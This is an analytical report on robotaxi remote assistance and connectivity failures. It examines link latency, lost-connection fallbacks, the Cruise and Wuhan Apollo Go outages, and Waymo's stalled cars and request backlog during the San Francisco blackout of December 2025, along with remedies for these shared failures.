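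Moving the work overseas does make the connection slower, as the senator's office says, but the effect is small for the work that Waymo's Philippine agents do. An extra 100 ms in each direction adds 0.2 seconds to an exchange that lasts several seconds. That makes almost no difference to a stationary car, and a car at 35 mph would travel about 3 metres further. An agent in the Philippines who decides half a second sooner than a colleague in Michigan more than makes up for the slower link.

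The same gap would matter much more for remote driving, which Waymo's Philippine agents do not do. With a delay of 250 ms in each direction, the link alone would add half a second between turning the wheel and seeing the result, well above the delay that made people drive worse in the 2019 study.

Waymo has published only median delays, so half of its transmissions take longer than those figures, by an unknown amount. A route across the Pacific might produce more long delays than a domestic one. But if most long delays come from the car's own mobile connection, moving the work to Arizona would do little to reduce them. Waymo could settle this by publishing the delay of the slowest 1% of transmissions for each centre. On current figures, delay is a strong reason never to let overseas agents drive, but only a weak reason to stop them from answering questions.

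## Can the vehicle reach a safe stop when the connection fails?

A slow connection shows the operator an old picture, and a failed one leaves the vehicle with no operator. The companies say that a failed connection is also safe, because the vehicle can bring itself to a stop. This is more plausible for a car driving normally beside a free kerb than for one that has already stopped in a junction because its ADS could not find a way to proceed.

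### How a vehicle detects a lost link

A vehicle can't receive a message saying that its connection has failed, so its software has to infer the failure from missing messages. The usual method is a heartbeat, a small numbered and time-stamped message that the vehicle and the company's server send each other at a fixed interval, often several times a second. If none arrives within a set time, each side treats the connection as lost, though the modem may try another network first.

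The time limit is a compromise between stopping needlessly and driving too far without a connection. The four-second delays that Fezeu's team observed in Minneapolis cleared on their own, so a two-second limit might make cars pull over for faults that would soon clear. With a one-minute limit, a car at 35 mph could travel 940 metres while nobody could reach it. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles are often designed to stop if they cannot reach an operator in time, but the office's findings don't include the time limits in seconds.

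A heartbeat can also be misleading, because a message that small may get through a congested network that delays video. The vehicle then registers a healthy link while the operator sees video that is several seconds old, or no video at all. To detect this problem, the software also has to check the age of the video.

### Drive on, pull over or stop

A vehicle that has lost the link can carry on driving, pull over, or stop in its lane.

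The vehicle can keep driving when the connection fails because steering and braking don't depend on it. But nobody can hear the passengers while the connection is down, and the vehicle can't get remote help at the next obstacle. Most of the companies therefore describe pulling over as the normal response. That requires a working ADS, a free space and often a lane change. Stopping in the lane requires the least from the vehicle, so it is the natural choice when the driving software may be faulty, but the stopped vehicle is then an obstacle in the road.

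SAE International's definition of a "minimal risk condition" covers both kinds of stop. A company could therefore truthfully say that all of its vehicles reach a minimal risk condition on their own, even if some of them end up stopped in traffic.

According to the AVSC guidance, an ADS is designed to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed its capabilities, and the same circumstances trigger requests for remote assistance. A vehicle that gets no answer should therefore still be able to reach a minimal risk condition, though in practice this may mean staying where the problem began.

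### The car that was already waiting

The companies' reasoning works best for a car that doesn't need help when the link fails. The outcome depends on what the vehicle was doing at that moment:

| When the link fails, the vehicle is | What it can still do | What is left to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Driving normally | Finish the trip or pull over | Little, if there is space at the kerb |
| Waiting for an answer it could do without | Settle the question itself, then pull over | A short delay |
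| Waiting because it has found no acceptable path | Stay put | An obstacle, until the link returns or somebody arrives |
| Stopped after a collision | Stay put | Remote staff can't look around the car or speak to the people in it |
| Moving under remote driving | Brake | A car halfway through a manoeuvre |

The third row is the hard case because the car has lost its connection to the operator when it needs help. Pulling over requires a path, just as continuing does, so a car that cannot find a path round a double-parked lorry may be equally unable to find one to the kerb beyond it.

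This is less common with Waymo's cars because they tend to request help early, and some of those waiting could proceed without an answer. Motional's vehicles have usually stopped or slowed sharply before they request help, which removes the danger of a car moving without a plan but still leaves an obstacle in the road.

The two problems in the hard case can have the same cause, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a rare coincidence. A large crowd is difficult for the ADS to interpret and also overloads the mobile network. A power cut turns off the traffic lights and, once the batteries at the mobile masts run down, the masts too.

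### One mast, one cable, one server

A car can carry several SIM cards and switch between mobile carriers when one fails. How much this helps depends on what the carriers share. They often rent space on the same mast, send their traffic through the same fibre-optic cable and draw power from the same local supply. Every car in the fleet may also depend on one set of company servers.

| What fails | Which vehicles lose contact | Does a second carrier help? |
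|---|---|---|
| The car's modem | One | No, unless it has a separate modem |
| One carrier's radio equipment on a mast | Those nearby that use that carrier | Usually |
| A mast, cable or power supply that both carriers use | Those nearby | No |
| Network capacity, because of a crowd | Those near the crowd | Partly, since the crowd uses every carrier |
| One carrier's central network | All those using that carrier, perhaps nationwide | Yes |
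| The company's server | Possibly the whole fleet | No |

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of shared parts with the beta-factor model. Let p be the share of time that each of two connections is down, and β the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause and take down both. The share of time with no connection at all is then:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each connection is down 1% of the time. If the failures were independent (β = 0), both connections would be down at once 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), this rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Almost all of that 0.11% comes from shared causes, and a third SIM card that used the same mast would not reduce that part.

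The server is the worst of the shared parts to lose because its failure can cut off every car in a city. A failed modem cuts off only one car, and the company can send somebody to it. If the server fails, staff may also lose the map they use to decide where to send people.

### Cruise loses touch with its cars

Something similar happened to Cruise twice within six weeks in 2022. WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) reconstructed both outages from internal messages and documents.

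On the evening of 18 May, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Staff could not see where the cars were or speak to the riders. They also couldn't use the system Cruise had built to let remote operators steer stranded cars to the side of the road, because it depended on the same connection whose loss had stranded the cars. This is one of the clearest common-cause failures in the public record on robotaxis.

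Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo disputed part of this, telling WIRED that the cars stuck on 18 May "were able to move over" thanks to the company's fallback systems. The internal documentation described cars stopped in the street. Both accounts could be true if the cars stopped first and moved later, or if only some of them moved. Staff had no view of the fleet during the outage, so Cruise must have relied on records it recovered afterwards. It did not say how many cars had moved over, how soon, or where they ended up. Testo did not respond to questions about several other incidents in which Cruise cars had stopped in traffic.

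The events of 28 June are harder to reconcile with a reliable fallback. Within an hour and a half, almost 60 Cruise cars across San Francisco lost contact with a company server and stopped working. Up to 20 of them jammed part of the downtown area, some standing in crosswalks. Near Golden Gate Park, a driver, Calvin Hu, pulled up around midnight behind two Cruise cars that did not move when the light turned green. A third stood in the next lane and more stopped behind him, boxing in Hu, another driver and a bus for disabled passengers. Hu escaped by driving over the median kerb. He estimated that the blockade lasted at least 15 minutes.

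These cars didn't pull over, although Cruise said it programmed its vehicles to do so when they had a technical problem. Perhaps the fallback failed, or perhaps the cars had stopped so close together that they had already blocked each other's way to the kerb.

Nobody outside Cruise knows why the server became unreachable. Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours* reports that Cruise publicly mentioned only an "issue" that had caused some vehicles "to cluster together". DatacenterDynamics found no outage at the time at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud services Cruise used. That would point to a fault in Cruise's own systems, but DatacenterDynamics dated the incident to late July instead of late June, so it may have checked the wrong month. It also reported that staff had to retrieve every car by hand.

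An anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission in May 2022 that the company lost contact with its driverless vehicles "with regularity", and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover them. A single letter is weak evidence of how often this happened, but the outage that followed in June fits its description.

Bryant Walker Smith told WIRED that losing the link might also have violated Cruise's permits. California requires a driverless-car company to certify that each vehicle and its passengers have a two-way link to an employee who oversees the vehicle remotely. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it would meet with Cruise, but neither it nor the commission would say how the outages might affect the permits.

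### The jam in North Beach

On 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped on Grant Avenue in San Francisco's North Beach with their hazard lights on. The commission had voted the day before to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services in the city. Pictures of the stopped cars spread quickly.

Cruise first blamed "wireless connectivity issues", as reported in the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). City police agreed, saying that crowds at the Outside Lands music festival had overloaded the mobile network. A Cruise manager texted city supervisor Aaron Peskin that the poor connection had affected the company's ability to reroute the cars remotely. Peskin said Cruise was considering building its own mobile network in San Francisco.

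The festival was in Golden Gate Park, several miles across the city from North Beach, so the explanation was a little odd. Cruise changed it a few days later. According to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it. The cars started moving again after about 15 minutes.

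The correction did not rule out a connection problem, because Cruise also said that "limited bandwidth issues" had slowed its advisers' guidance to several cars. It isn't clear how much of this applied to North Beach. Part of the statement was about streets near Golden Gate Park, where slow data and dense crowds had forced field staff to move some cars in person. Peskin replied that, whatever had disabled the cars, the advisers had been unable to reach them in time.

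If Cruise's second account is right, the North Beach jam is a mild version of the hard case. A pedestrian stopped the lead car, but once the car was waiting for advice, a poor connection could turn a brief interruption into a long one. The network may therefore have contributed, but it would be wrong to count the jam as a network failure that stopped ten cars.

KTVU also reported that Cruise said its cars would try to pull off the road if the network failed, and could still drive without remote support. What happened on Grant Avenue didn't test this, because the cars' connection was slow but had not failed.

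### A hundred cars in Wuhan

The largest recent case began on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, when driverless taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, started stopping in the road. The first reports came at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Some had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police said nobody was injured.

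One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. Lu's trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic. Customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason.

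Police have confirmed less about the cause than many later accounts suggest. Their preliminary finding was a "system failure", but they did not say which system. Apollo Go's customer service staff spoke of network problems. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. This inference is reasonable, but Zhu had no inside knowledge, and a faulty software update could also stop many cars together. By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and that this had made them stop where they were.

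A Wuhan transport official said on 2 April that the city would publish the findings of its investigation. Five months later, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Passengers' accounts differ on whether emergency calls worked. One told reporters that the car moved jerkily, turned a corner and stopped, and that the screen then showed a message about an abnormal driving system. The passenger pressed the emergency button, and an agent answered within seconds and said there was a network fault. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system cut off every emergency call another passenger made, and that this passenger had to dial customer service more than 20 times. So at least one car could still carry a voice call. The emergency button may use a separate connection, or the failure may have been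 partial.

The number of stopped cars also suggests a partial failure. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 vehicles in Wuhan in late 2024, according to Caixin Global. If every car on the road had lost a server it needed to keep driving, well over 100 would probably have stopped, even with many others parked or charging. The fault may have hit only one part of the backend, or cars may have stopped only when they needed something from it.

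Lu said that his car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. If he is right about the order of events, the car could drive and had somewhere to go, and lacked only an instruction or permission. That would be strong evidence against the idea that a vehicle can reach a safe stop on its own when the connection fails. But service might have happened to come back at about that time.

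Comparable evidence from American fleets in 2025 and 2026 is limited. Waymo cars stood still in San Francisco intersections during the December 2025 blackout, but the company blamed a backlog of requests, so the event is not a confirmed connection failure.

### When a stop is not safe

Unnamed industry insiders told the Chinese outlet The Paper that the Wuhan cars stopped as "a proactive strategy by the system to ensure safety", EVMagz reported. But Zhu, whom Wang quotes, thinks affected vehicles should ideally pull over to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes.

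Whether stopping at once is defensible depends on what failed. If a car's own driving software has broken down, braking immediately may be the least bad option. But losing a server is not evidence of a fault in the car's cameras or brakes. A car in good order can drive as well after the link fails as it did before, and should be able to use the next minute to reach an exit. If a lost connection did make the Wuhan cars halt in the middle of elevated roads, their designers made a bad choice.

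Where the car stops matters more than the stop itself. A car stopped at a kerb or in a parking bay is no more dangerous than any other parked car, and a long outage delays the passenger.

Stopping in a live lane is more dangerous, especially on a fast road at night. In its analysis of the Cruise accident, Exponent estimated that a driver takes two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who then brakes hard on a dry road therefore needs about 80 to 100 metres to stop from 80 km/h, compared with 22 to 30 metres from 30 km/h. Hazard lights help, but some drivers in Wuhan still failed to stop in time. Wang mentions videos of robotaxis hit from behind, and Caixin Global reported minor collisions. Passengers must either stay in the stopped car or walk through traffic.

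Traffic approaching an intersection is usually slower but comes from more directions, and one stopped car can block two streets. The stopped car can also be hit. WIRED's account of Cruise includes a crash on 3 June 2022 in which a Cruise car stopped partway through a left turn and an oncoming Toyota Prius struck it. Both the Cruise employee in the car and the Prius driver sought medical treatment. The remote connection played no part in the crash, and Cruise reported that the Prius had sped straight ahead from a right-turn lane.

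A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may endanger a patient elsewhere. A human driver who sees flashing lights can mount the kerb or creep forward to open a gap. A robotaxi may be able to do the same if its ADS interprets the situation correctly, but if it needs remote advice and has no connection, the ambulance crew has to find another way round or move the car. Screens in the stranded Cruise cars of 2022 displayed a message asking first responders to contact the company, which is of little use if the company cannot reach the car either. Peskin said that no emergency vehicle could have got through the narrow street in North Beach. None of these accounts describes a patient being harmed, and WIRED judged that the 2022 outages appeared to have caused inconvenience and not injuries. However, a 15-minute delay would matter a great deal in a cardiac arrest, so luck may partly explain why there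 is no known victim.

How a vehicle should respond to a lost connection depends on what else is wrong. It should leave the lane if it is otherwise working and traffic is clear, but stay where it is if it has just hit something. Moving after a collision can cause further harm, as it did when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

Chinese regulators have since written rules on this. China suspended its robotaxi authorisations for several months after the outage and restored them in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). Riders in some outlying districts of Wuhan could hail the cars again from August. In November Apollo Go was running road tests in one of those districts to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

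On 30 July China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving, GB 44721-2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and specifies when a vehicle must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The column *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes the version submitted for approval in June, which says that an ADS must not rely on remote assistance to perform the driving task. If communication becomes unstable, the vehicle must manage with its own systems, for example by slowing down and pulling over. An earlier draft described stopping "without obstructing traffic", according to EVMagz. That is stricter than SAE International's definition.

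Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) explains that the draft allowed remote assistance in situations the system cannot handle, including collisions and malfunctions. A Level 4 car could therefore still be standing in the road waiting for advice when the link fails.

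## What happens when a whole fleet asks for help at once?

A robotaxi with a good connection can still wait a long time for help if many other cars request it at once. A company can run a large fleet with few remote operators because cars normally run into trouble at different times and places. But a citywide power cut turns off hundreds of traffic lights together, so every car in the area faces the same problem within a short time.

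### The blackout hour by hour

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's most exact account of the day is its 30 January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides in the state. Most of the times in the table come from that filing (Waymo, 2026). The 2:30 p.m. entry comes from *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025), and the time of the public announcement comes from Mission Local (2025).

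| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 2:30 p.m. | A caller to 311, the city's complaints line, reports a stalled Waymo car at a dark signal on Geary Boulevard |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests climb well above their usual volume, and agents take longer to answer |
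| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and tells cars to park or return to the depot |
| Shortly after 7 p.m. | Waymo announces the suspension |
| Sunday 21 December | Waymo resumes service except where the power is still out |

Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell date the start of the blackout to 2:30 p.m., so a smaller, earlier fault may have caused the lights to fail at noon. Waymo knew by 3 p.m. that the outage was serious enough to affect its own buildings. That was two hours before the requests piled up and almost three hours before it stopped taking passengers.

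Between 4:30 p.m. and just after 10 p.m., callers to 311 filed 20 reports of Waymo cars impeding traffic, which suggests the suspension didn't clear the streets quickly. An empty car still has to drive to the depot, and in a blackout that means passing through more intersections with dark signals.

It isn't clear how far the suspension was Waymo's own idea. According to Axios, Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road and that the company complied. Waymo attributed the decision to conditions on the streets and did not mention the call in its filing. Nobody has published the time of the call.

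### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of just under two per car. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled ones. Waymo had fewer cars than that in San Francisco. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell put the city's fleet at 800 to 1,000.

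More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with somebody fetching the car. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way. Waymo later told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two cars.

The 96% figure doesn't include how long the cars stood there. At two minutes each, 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours, and the true total could be several times higher. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

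In other respects the count makes the evening look worse than it was. Waymo told the commission that some cars had stopped not at dark signals but behind a stationary vehicle, at a congested merge or because of other people's erratic driving. The company also argued that only an expert review of each stop could confirm whether the car needed help. However, the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and a car that stands in a junction for 90 seconds can also hold up a bus.

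Three days after the blackout, Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that its cars had "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed would presumably count as a success, so some of the 1,593 stops may be included in these crossings. The two figures imply at most about 23 long stops per 100 crossings, and probably fewer, because many of the stops happened elsewhere.

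### Why the cars waited

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the ADS first sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo wrote that it set up these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Several things probably lowered the ADS's confidence that evening. The sun set just before 5 p.m., about when the requests surged, and a dead signal is harder to see on an unlit street. Traffic was also heavy, and police officers were directing it by hand at some junctions. Waymo's cars still had trouble with hand signals almost a year later. In November 2026 the company recalled its software after a car had followed an officer's directions and then collided when something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo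 Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update on 6 November.

The requests then went to a limited number of agents. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide two months later, but has not said how many were working on 20 December or how many could answer questions about traffic lights. Sharing agents between cities helps in a local emergency, because agents who would otherwise be waiting for a call from Phoenix can help cars in San Francisco. But a blackout in one city could also slow help in another. Waymo has not reported whether that happened.

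The order in which agents take requests also matters. Smith noticed in images from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a line, an answer for the third is useless until the first has moved. A company that treats every car as a separate case can therefore keep its agents busy without getting traffic moving. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since introduced a kind of triage for operational problems, though it isn't clear whether this covers requests from the cars.

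The evidence on the mobile network is less consistent. On 22 December, a Waymo spokesperson blamed the scale of the power cut in an email to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell of The San Francisco Standard, and said that "its impact on local connectivity resulted in some delays to those confirmations". In a blog post the next day, Waymo instead described a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and did not mention connectivity. The January filing also attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests. Waymo has not explained the change.

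The network can't have failed completely. Agents could not have faced a backlog unless the cars' requests were getting through, and Waymo says it directed the fleet to pull over and park, which also required a connection. But a weak network could have made the backlog worse. If the video takes an extra 20 seconds to load, the agent spends that much longer on each car, and the cars behind it in the queue wait longer. Waymo's two explanations are therefore compatible, and the later one may just be less complete.

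### How a queue builds up

An invented example shows how sharply the outcome can change. Suppose 40 agents are free to answer questions about dark signals and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can clear 80 requests a minute. Suppose also that 829 cars are driving in the affected area and each meets a dark signal every three minutes, which makes about 276 crossings a minute.

The agents can answer 80 requests a minute. If 20% of the cars ask for confirmation, the agents receive about 55 requests a minute. Some cars may wait briefly when several requests arrive together, but no lasting queue forms. If 40% ask, the agents receive about 111 requests a minute, and the queue grows by about 31 a minute. After about five minutes, 160 cars are waiting and a new car has to wait two minutes for an agent. From then on, every new request becomes a stoppage event.

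The growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests. With 160 cars in the queue and 40 being helped, only 629 are still driving, and they send about 84 requests a minute. If we account for this slowdown from the start, it takes closer to 14 minutes for the wait to reach two minutes. The queue levels off at about 190 cars, when the cars still driving send requests as fast as the agents can answer them, and it stays there until something else changes.

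| Share of cars that ask | Time per answer | Requests per minute at first | Answers per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 seconds | 55 | 80 | No lasting queue |
| 40% | 30 seconds | 111 | 80 | About 190 cars waiting roughly 2.4 minutes each |
| 20% | 60 seconds | 55 | 40 | About 190 cars waiting roughly 4.7 minutes each |

The last row shows the effect of a slow connection or a confusing junction. Doubling the time per answer produces as long a queue as doubling the number of cars that ask, but each car waits twice as long.

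Real streets could make things worse than this arithmetic suggests. Cars waiting at a junction cause congestion, which makes the junction harder to interpret, so more cars ask for help and agents take longer to understand each scene. Agents who can see a long queue may also hurry and make more mistakes. Waymo has not reported how accurate the agents' answers were that evening.

The example is also much busier than San Francisco was. If Waymo's cars made all of their 7,000 crossings between noon and 5:55 p.m., they averaged about 20 a minute. Forty agents taking 30 seconds per request could have handled 80 a minute, enough to keep up even if every crossing had produced a request. If all 7,000 crossings had instead happened in the 55 minutes before the suspension, the average would have been 127 a minute, and the agents would have fallen behind only if more than 63% of the crossings had produced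 requests.

So a surge of quick questions about dark traffic lights doesn't easily explain the backlog alone. Perhaps far fewer than 40 agents were available, or a typical answer took much longer than 30 seconds. The gridlock may also have produced many requests about other problems, such as blocked lanes, which take longer to solve than a yes-or-no question. A poor connection could also have contributed. The count of completed crossings misses cars that never got across and repeated requests from the same car, but the gap is large enough that Waymo's short explanation looks incomplete.

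### An ambulance, two fires and a hotline

On 2 March 2026 a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo and the city's emergency services about the blackout. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the Department of Emergency Management, said her dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent long periods on hold, in one case 53 minutes.

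The hotline is supposed to help when a car's own request has not solved the problem. A firefighter who finds a robotaxi in the way can phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move it. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the committee that crews can't always get through on the hotline and that the operator sometimes can't move the car, KQED reported. Firefighters then have to move it themselves, which Carroll complained turns them into "default roadside assistance".

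SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that had delayed its answers to the cars. If so, the blackout overloaded the remote operator and its backup together. This is a common-cause failure that could happen without anything at Waymo breaking, because people and procedures that cope on an ordinary Saturday ran out of capacity.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood had described the two fires in December, placing the second in Chinatown, but a fire department spokesperson could not confirm the incidents at the time. At the hearing, Rabbitt described a car that had driven into an area the department had marked for vehicles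 to avoid, forcing a firefighter to leave other work at the scene to deal with it (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, ABC7).

The ambulance is the most serious case and the least well documented. SFCTA gives no details of the patient or of why the crew could not go round the car for 40 minutes. SFCTA also confuses stops with vehicles in its summary, so the ambulance service's log would be better evidence. Waymo told the commission in January that it could not speculate about first responders' experience, and mentioned only the two cars that responders had moved by hand.

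Less dramatic obstructions were probably far more common. One 311 caller waited almost 15 minutes to cross a junction because a Waymo car was blocking the bus. A resident told Fortune that five of the cars had crowded the junction outside his apartment and his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, accepted full responsibility for what he called "communication gaps". From 1 July 2026, AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, requires robotaxi companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The longest hold on 20 December lasted more than 50 minutes. But a company can meet the requirement by answering quickly, even if the car then takes half an hour to move.

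We could learn more from the blackout if other companies had reported how their cars behaved. Zoox was also running robotaxis in San Francisco, but did not respond when Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell asked whether it had problems. Its answer might have shown whether stopping at dark signals is a hazard of robotaxis in general or of Waymo's practice of having its cars ask remote staff first.

### Fewer questions and earlier warnings

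Waymo's main remedy is to make its cars request help less often. The company can now mark a region as blacked out and alert the fleet. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the supervisors that during a regionwide outage, cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance."

In the invented example, cutting the share of cars that ask for help from 40% to 20% would remove the queue. Without that cut, keeping up with requests would take 56 agents instead of 40. The cut would also work immediately, while extra agents would have to log on first.

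The change drops requests that Waymo itself has called a safety redundancy, and it does so during blackouts, when cars face junctions with no signals, heavy traffic and impatient drivers. The loss is small if agents almost always answered "yes", but Waymo has not published how often they told a car to wait.

Some of the questions become unnecessary once a car has information about the outage. On an ordinary day, a car that detects an unlit signal has to account for the possibility that the light is facing another way or that glare is hiding it. In a district without power, a dead signal is by far the most likely explanation, so the information gives the car a better reason to proceed, not just permission to take more risk. It doesn't help the car predict whether the next driver will give way or work out what a police officer wants.

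The notice also has to reach the car over the mobile network, which a blackout can weaken. Cars that receive it before the masts lose power should be able to act on it without further contact, but a car that misses it will presumably keep sending requests over the same weak connection. The notice therefore has to go out early. Waymo has added internal alerts that respond to a sudden rise in requests about dead signals, but these can come only once requests are already rising, which in the invented example leaves a few minutes. On 20 December, the power cut at Waymo's own facilities could have warned it much earlier.

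Waymo has changed its operations too. Cooper told the committee that the company had revised its response to power cuts and improved its ability to bring in staff for major incidents. It has also given hotline dispatchers more training and promised to keep a line open to the city during large events. Jain said that Waymo analyses demand in detail and has "dynamic systems" that can add agents as demand rises. If those systems were in place in December, they didn't add enough agents.

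The supervisors wanted firmer commitments than they got. Cooper could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges. The fire and emergency departments recommended feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software so that cars would stay away from emergency scenes. Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing, though he offered to keep talking. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED the next day that Waymo's support operation was adequate for daily use but not for a disaster. Waymo had already told the state commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

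### A holiday jam and a flood

No later blackout of similar size appears to have tested these changes, but two other events in San Francisco showed how Waymo copes when many cars get stuck at once.

On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park in the north of San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody reported an injury. The traffic lights were not the problem, so information about a blackout would not have helped. More agents might not have helped much either, since advice can't move a car that has a flat battery or is boxed in by traffic.

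The second event was a storm on 18 November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. One blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets. But Waymo had tracked the storm, cut the number of cars on the road in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (The Machine Record, 2026). That looks like a better response than in December 2025, when the company kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after requests surged, though the storm was an easier test because storms can be forecast.

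Reducing the fleet works for almost any emergency, unlike telling cars about dead signals, which works only for power cuts. Waymo will probably need to reduce its fleet often. By August 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept running into situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Koopman told Axios afterward that the blackout was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. An earthquake gives a company no time to take cars off the road beforehand, and it can cut the power, damage the mobile network and block the way to the depot all at once.

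## What would make the remote operator a more independent backup?

A remote operator becomes more independent of the vehicle each time the company removes something the two share, such as a lens, a label, a mobile mast or a server. Each remedy deals with only some faults, so adding a third SIM card, for example, doesn't help when the camera is muddy.

| Shared fault | Remedy | What can still defeat it |
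|---|---|---|
| A dirty or broken camera | A camera elsewhere on the car that the ADS does not use | Fog, darkness, and anything hidden from the whole car |
| An object hidden from the car | Roadside cameras or another vehicle's cameras | Fog, power cuts and gaps in coverage |
| A wrong label from the ADS | Plain video, neutral questions, a second reviewer | A poor picture |
| An ADS error that produces no request | A separate, simpler trigger | Errors that the trigger misses too |
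| A failed mast, cable or local power supply | Carriers that share none of these, or a satellite | A fault in the company's servers |
| A failed server | A second set of servers, and instructions stored in the car | A faulty update sent to both sets |
| Too many requests at once | Early suspension of service, spare operators | Streets that are already blocked |

### A second view of the street

The cheapest improvement is a camera that the ADS does not use, mounted where dirt and glare affect it differently. A roof camera and a camera behind the windscreen rarely get dirty at the same time, and the wipers clean the glass in front of the windscreen camera. The extra camera needs its own power supply and video encoder, because otherwise a crashed computer would stop both pictures. The car can wait to transmit the extra video until an operator wants it. But an extra camera on the same car can't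 see through fog or around a parked lorry.

A camera under the car would have a narrower use. After the 2023 Cruise collision, it might have shown the remote staff that a pedestrian was trapped, but that would have helped only if the car had waited for them, and it did not. The camera and the rule about waiting are of little use without each other. Road dirt would also quickly cover the lens, so the car would have to check the lens at the start of every trip.

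Microphones work in the dark and when mud covers every camera lens. Speech needs at most about 64 kilobits per second, less than a fiftieth of what high-resolution video needs, so sound may still get through when the video has frozen. An operator could hear somebody shouting beside the car or a siren approaching. Street noise limits what the operator can make out, and silence doesn't prove that nobody is near the car.

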